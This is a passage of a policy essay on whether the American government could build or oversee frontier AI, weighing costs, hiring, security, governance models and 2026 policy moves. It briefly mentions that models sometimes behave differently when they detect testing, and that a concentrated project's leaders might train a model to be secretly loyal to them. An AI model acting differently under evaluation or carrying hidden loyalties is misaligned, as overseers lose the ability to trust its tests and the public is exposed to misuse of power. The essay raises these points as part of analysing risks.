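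The researchers explain this by saying that AI output and human work complement each other and are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one could not replace the other at all. A simplified version with one stage of AI work (*A*), one stage of human work (*H*) and equal weights shows what this implies:

output = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

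If AI work and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI work raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall but their total use did not. The study did not cover software that organisations build for their own use, which includes most government systems. The developers it studied chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers checked in several ways that the gains did not simply reflect busy periods. Better tools may take over more of the reviewing, which would raise the limit on the gains.

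Many delays in government software projects come from decisions that no programmer can make. A faster coding tool would not have helped CMS find out which states would use HealthCare.gov, or helped settle the rules of Universal Credit. It could even add to the strain on an agency with few engineers, because contractors would send those engineers far more code to check.

The tools could help most with prototypes. If a few officials and programmers can build a rough version of a benefits system in days, claimants can try it before anyone signs a large contract, which is what Brooks's task force wanted in 1987. Pahlka also suggests using AI to find ways to simplify the rules that make these systems complicated. She warns that if agencies use it only to cope with the rules, the rules could keep growing until nobody in the agency understands them.

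## Whether a government could run frontier AI development

Frontier AI development means building models that are among the most capable of their time. It combines construction, laboratory research and running a service for millions of people, and governments have been much better at the first two than at the third. An American government project could probably build the data centres, and could train competitive models if it managed to hire the people who know how. It would have more trouble running products and deciding when a model was safe enough to use.

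### The parts of the job

| Part | Closest earlier cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power and data centres | Hardware programmes | Engineers can specify a building and inspect the result |
| Chips | Hardware that the state has to buy | Very few companies can design or make them |
| Data | Administrative software | Laws and thousands of owners determine what a developer can use |
| Research and training runs | Laboratory codes | A small expert team works on one very large computer |
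| Safety testing | Laboratory codes, but without known equations | Testers cannot try every input |
| Security | The bomb project | Vetting and guards help, but a thief can copy a model in full |
| Products | Administrative software | Millions of untrained people use them in changing ways |

Governments have experience building power supplies. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* points to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity producer. In the 1920s Henry Ford tried to take over a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, but Congress refused and later put the river's power under public control. Kim cites campaigners who want a similar public role in computing, electricity and data. The TVA also shows the risk of delay, since it took more than 40 years to finish one of its nuclear reactors, Watts Bar 2.

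A government project would have to buy its chips, and could face delays like those of the Aurora supercomputer. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. But a government can get priority for its orders, as Groves did for scarce materials in 1942. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended giving AI equipment the Pentagon's top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

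A public body would have more trouble getting training data than a company would. The Apertus team left out text whose owners objected, and other public projects would come under pressure to do the same. The American government has tax and health records that no company can get, but separate agencies hold them under separate laws, which complicated the HealthCare.gov data hub.

Lockwood's objection that HealthCare.gov is the wrong comparison therefore holds for research and training, but it is weaker for data and products. A government could leave much of the product work to companies. Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's series of essays, predicts that a state project will build the first systems and that companies will later develop civilian uses, as Boeing used its work on military bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

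### Measuring a training run

In the longest stage of training, developers use a number called the loss to measure how badly a language model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is:

−ln(*p*)

The loss is 2.30 if a model gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent, and 0.69 if it gave 50 per cent. Engineers average the loss over many tokens and watch it fall as training continues. They also train small models first to estimate how low the large model's loss should go.

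Few of the failed software projects had a measure like this, so their managers often could not tell how much work remained. A training run is more like a rocket test than a benefits system in this respect, because its managers can usually see within days if it is going badly.

But neither a low loss nor, as Apertus showed, a large amount of compute guarantees a useful model. Developers also have to make good decisions about data and the later stages of training, and they cannot work out what to do next from any single number.

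In 2024 Lockwood challenged government laboratories to fully train a model with a trillion parameters, instead of running a few steps and writing a paper about it. The Swiss have since fully trained a model on a public supercomputer, but it had only 70 billion parameters.

### No complete test for safety

No acceptance test can show that a model will always behave safely. If testers send a model 10,000 requests and it does nothing harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would still allow nearly 30,000 failures a day.

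Even this limit assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. People who want help with a crime will look for requests that the testers missed. Researchers have also found that models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

A government cannot buy a safe model as it would a standard product, because it needs people who can weigh incomplete evidence and have the authority to stop a release. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because some safety measurements look ambiguous, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model. He is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently, but he prefers that option to leaving them to start-ups.

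NASA could make this kind of decision about the Shuttle because its engineers understood the faults and it could move launch dates. When CMS opened HealthCare.gov, it had few such engineers and thought it could not change the date.

### Keeping a model secret

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone requires a government project. A model's parameters are a file, and anyone who steals it has the finished product. He doubts that a private company could keep the file from Chinese intelligence without the state's help in vetting its staff and guarding its data centres.

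Lockwood replies that the facilities where companies train their best models are at least as secure as classified data centres, because the companies share the government's fear of foreign spies. He asks for evidence that government is better at keeping secrets. The American government has had serious breaches. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which it copied for its first test. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency.

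The Soviet Union still had to build reactors before it could use the bomb secrets Klaus Fuchs supplied from Los Alamos. Someone who stole an AI model would need only enough computers to run it, so a government would have to guard its models better than the United States guarded those secrets.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any work people can do. The essay adds that a single project would have more money for security and fewer systems to protect, but would attract more determined attacks. It also points out that the government could impose or supply strong security without taking over development.

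### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is more than 2 per cent of American GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent in their peak years, which today would be about $125 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the four companies' planned spending.

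A government would not need to match the companies' total, because much of it pays for computers that serve customers, and Amazon's share includes warehouses. Training a model takes much less. Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Apertus this gives:

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

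A draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would require permission for training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about 160 times as many as Apertus used. If Apertus cost $12 million in rented GPU time, a run that large would cost about $1.9 billion at the same price and efficiency. Experiments and failed attempts would add a great deal, but $125 billion a year would probably be enough to train frontier models.

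It is much less certain that Congress would provide the money, since both chambers have already rejected a far smaller request for the Energy Department's AI work. Lockwood also asks what would happen to a public AI project when Congress failed to pass a budget. He worked at a government laboratory during one such lapse, and his employer could keep paying him because it was a contractor. A data centre full of idle GPUs, however, would lose large sums within days. The US-China commission anticipated part of this problem and recommended authorising the government to sign multiyear contracts.

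### Hiring the researchers

Aschenbrenner expects the core research team of a national project to have a few hundred people. Paying 300 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $3 billion a year, less than 0.5 per cent of the four companies' capital spending, so a country that could afford the data centres could also afford the researchers.

Government employment rules would make it hard to staff a frontier AI project. The main federal pay scale stops at about $200,000. Some agencies can pay certain specialists more, but Lockwood doubts that any government could justify paying AI researchers more than the president's $400,000 salary to compete with private firms. He calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for public AI and says pay is only part of it. Good researchers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its strongest performers, and he thinks government offers little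 to people stuck working with a bad colleague.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government created in 2023 and which tests advanced models, is the best evidence that a state can hire frontier AI researchers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It advertised research jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay.

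The institute has tested models from leading companies before their release, which would have been difficult without staff the companies respected. Its experience suggests that interesting work and a public purpose can make up for much lower pay, at least for some people.

But the institute's staff examine models that other people have built. A frontier developer also needs people who know how to plan very large training runs, and only a few companies offer that experience. Someone who takes a government job to make AI safer may not want to help build a more powerful model. So Britain's success is stronger evidence that a government could hire enough people to judge a contractor's work than that it could hire a complete development team.

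The institute is also relevant to a dispute over whether governments should build their own frontier models for safety research. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), published by a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, proposes that the government own and operate cloud computing, data and models. One of its reasons is that public researchers need their own frontier models to study safety properly. Lockwood argues that matching the largest companies for this purpose would be impossibly expensive and that the government should work with them instead. The British institute does work with the companies, though its access to unreleased models depends largely on their cooperation.

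### Arguments for a government project

The main supporters of a state role want quite different things. The US-China commission called for a new Manhattan Project and proposed to pay for it through contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It wanted the government to fund and direct the work more than to do it.

Aschenbrenner presents his view mainly as a forecast. He expected American officials to become frightened by AI in 2026 or 2027 and some form of government project to exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might agree to merge into it, "voluntarily" in name at least. His stronger argument is that if AI becomes the most powerful weapon in the world, an elected government should command it, as it commands nuclear weapons.

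Aschenbrenner also thinks a government that steps in only at the last minute will be far more chaotic than one that prepares for a couple of years. Before the Manhattan Project, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and for much of 1941 American officials ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Universal Credit and HealthCare.gov support his view, since the British and American governments began building them under deadlines that left little time to learn.

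*The National Security Case for Public AI* proposes the most state ownership, but its public AI would exist alongside private companies regulated like utilities. It argues that officials with their own experts could better judge contractors' offers and would not depend on a firm whose owner disagreed with government policy. The Shuttle and the FBI's Sentinel support the point about judging contractors. Lockwood replies that the Energy Department's laboratories already have this expertise while relying heavily on private firms, so the government does not need to own every layer of the technology to get it.

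### Arguments against

Writing for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that a government that owned AI companies would have to pick the firms and technical approaches itself. Japan's Fifth Generation project and South Korea's elimination of Motif illustrate this danger.

A government can back more than one approach, though, as Groves and the weapons laboratories did. Thierer's objection is strongest against a single national laboratory with one director and one plan. He would deal with AI's risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

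An opinion piece excerpted by OODA Loop cites the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb project's plants and laboratories after the war, as a warning. It says the commission put weapons ahead of electricity, which could otherwise have become almost free. Electricity that cheap is hard to believe, given how far nuclear plants have exceeded their budgets. But the commission did have military priorities, and a national AI project set up to beat China would probably have them too.

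Lockwood's most important point is that the government has been a great innovator when nobody could make money from the work. No company was hiring physicists away from Los Alamos to build a rival bomb, or racing NASA to the Moon. AI companies already sell what a government project would produce, so they can outbid it for staff, and they have more reason to hurry. Recruitment would therefore probably be harder now than the Manhattan Project suggests.

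Nighohossian predicted in the Washington Examiner that a government model would be obsolete by the time it was finished. This is plausible if officials specify the model years in advance, but less plausible if they give a laboratory a budget and broad freedom to change its plans.

### Concentrated power

In a 2024 essay, Forethought called it very unclear whether merging Western AGI development into one project would be good or bad. Its best guess was that merging would do harm overall, mainly because of the power it would give to a few people. Forethought listed bureaucracy, reduced innovation and Chinese attempts to interfere as possible causes of delay, but the combined compute of several companies could outweigh these and make the project faster.

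A single project would have no American competitor to expose its mistakes. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind it. Its leaders might also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders would have the skills to notice. Forethought thinks the project would make a coup easier because it would work closely with the president's administration.

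Aschenbrenner worries about the same danger but thinks private companies create it. He argues that a chief executive in sole control of a superhuman system could overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and military law have restrained American governments for centuries. He adds that the special arrangements AI companies had made to control their executives failed the first time anyone tested them.

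Forethought accepts that officials could design safeguards, such as limits on what the project may do or rules allowing many companies to adapt and sell its models. But it argues that a government could reverse these policies, whereas competition restrains companies whether or not anyone in power wants it to. The abrupt closure of 18F in 2025 is a small example of how quickly a government can reverse a policy.

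This objection becomes more serious if the government project is competent, so hiring better engineers would not answer it. Most other objections assume the project would be incompetent.

### Whether slower development would be a loss

People who fear advanced AI may see bureaucracy as an advantage because it gives researchers more time to make the systems safe. Forethought argues in its international proposal that a project with a temporary monopoly could slow down during the most dangerous period, and that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable.

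The delay helps only if the project controls when it happens. Researchers can use a pause to study a problem that tests have found, but a year lost to a dispute over where to build a data centre gives them nothing to study, and rivals keep working in the meantime. Many of the delays in the government software projects were wasted in much the same way.

A faster project could even have more time to pause, since a country with a long lead can stop for a while without losing it. But Forethought points out that if politicians justify the project as a race against China, they will find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, just as NASA found it hard to stop before the Apollo 1 fire.

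### Four ways to organise it

| Form | Who employs the researchers | What the government must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct development | The civil service | Hire a full research team, pay it competitively and run every stage |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | A university or company | Choose good leaders, fund them for years and judge their results |
| Public-private consortium | Several companies | Settle disputes between rivals and act as systems integrator |
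| Nationalised companies | The same companies, under state control | Pay the owners, keep the staff and avoid running the research from above |

Direct development is the hardest of these options for the American government. The in-house teams that finished Sentinel and Universal Credit show that public employees can complete difficult software, but those teams did not have to compete with the world's richest companies for a small group of recruits. Direct development would also leave a project most exposed to hiring freezes and changes of administration.

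A contractor-operated laboratory, like Los Alamos, avoids the civil service pay scale and some of its procedures. Pay would still be limited, because on most cost-plus contracts the government reimburses salaries only up to a cap, which was $646,000 in 2024. The laboratory would therefore need an exception from Congress to attract the leading researchers. Experience with the weapons codes suggests that a new laboratory would also take years to build a strong team.

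The government could start sooner with a consortium, because the companies already have the staff and the chips. Aschenbrenner thinks it might take the form of defence contracts or a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the state. The firms would have to share methods they now keep secret from one another, and someone would have to decide whose model to develop. A consortium would need an integrator with the authority NASA had on Apollo to avoid the confusion of HealthCare.gov's first build.

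Forethought has worked out an international version based on Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would pay for much larger training runs than those companies pay for now. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but choosing the company or releasing a model would take a two-thirds majority. Members would ban frontier training outside the project unless the project had approved it.

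Governments would need little engineering skill under this proposal but a great deal of judgment, since several countries would have to agree on whether a model was ready. The supermajority requirement would make it harder for any one country to misuse the project, but it could delay an urgent decision. Forethought's author has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

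Nationalisation means the state takes ownership or control of AI companies, which goes further than buying their products, regulating them or holding a minority share. It would give the government working laboratories at once, but the government could not force the researchers to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Many staff at AI companies also own shares and expect to become rich from them, so the state would have to replace that incentive.

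The US president probably could not nationalise the frontier AI companies alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills without Congress. The government would also have to pay the owners roughly market value, in addition to the cost of any new data centres.

Of the four options, a consortium or a contractor-operated laboratory makes the best use of what the American state has done well. A consortium could begin sooner, but a laboratory would depend less on companies whose interests might change. In either case, the government would need a strong technical staff of its own. Under the 10 per cent rule of thumb from the Pentagon's 1987 advisers, a project with 2,000 researchers and engineers would need about 200 public employees who could judge their work. That is about twice the technical staff that the UK AI Security Institute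 had by 2025.

### American policy in 2026

The American government has moved towards owning shares in AI companies rather than developing AI itself. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), reports emerged in July that Altman had discussed offering the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. He suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund.

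The idea divides both parties' usual supporters. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the government shares in private firms after calling Democrats socialists.

Trump said no when asked in late September whether he would nationalise the leading laboratories. He was less definite about buying shares in them, saying "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a government stake in the company.

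Such purchases are already common elsewhere. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported in December that the administration was also considering a stake in Nvidia. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration had acquired its stakes without approval from Congress. By February 2026 the government had committed about $10 billion in exchange for its stakes, most of it for roughly 10 per cent of Intel.

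A minority stake could give the public a share of AI's profits, but it would not provide the government with researchers or a model. Some campaigners want "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety. To use such a veto well, officials would have to know when a model was dangerous, so even this limited form of control would need the kind of staff that Britain has hired.

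On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with leading technology companies, along with an executive order on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord relies on stronger internal controls and outside safety audits. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

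Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer who used to run the financial markets regulator. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not act as a research laboratory.

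The force's charter leaves risk management mainly to industry. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* says the force will review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents and recommend ways to respond better under existing law. A separate Justice Department task force, which the department announced in November, coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

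Neither body pays for AI development, directs it or builds anything. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 therefore looks less likely than when he made it, though a serious incident could change the politics quickly.

Clayton's group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* describes as the federal government's responsibility for the technology. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The administration can extend the group's work or transfer it to a permanent agency, which would have to find its own technical staff.
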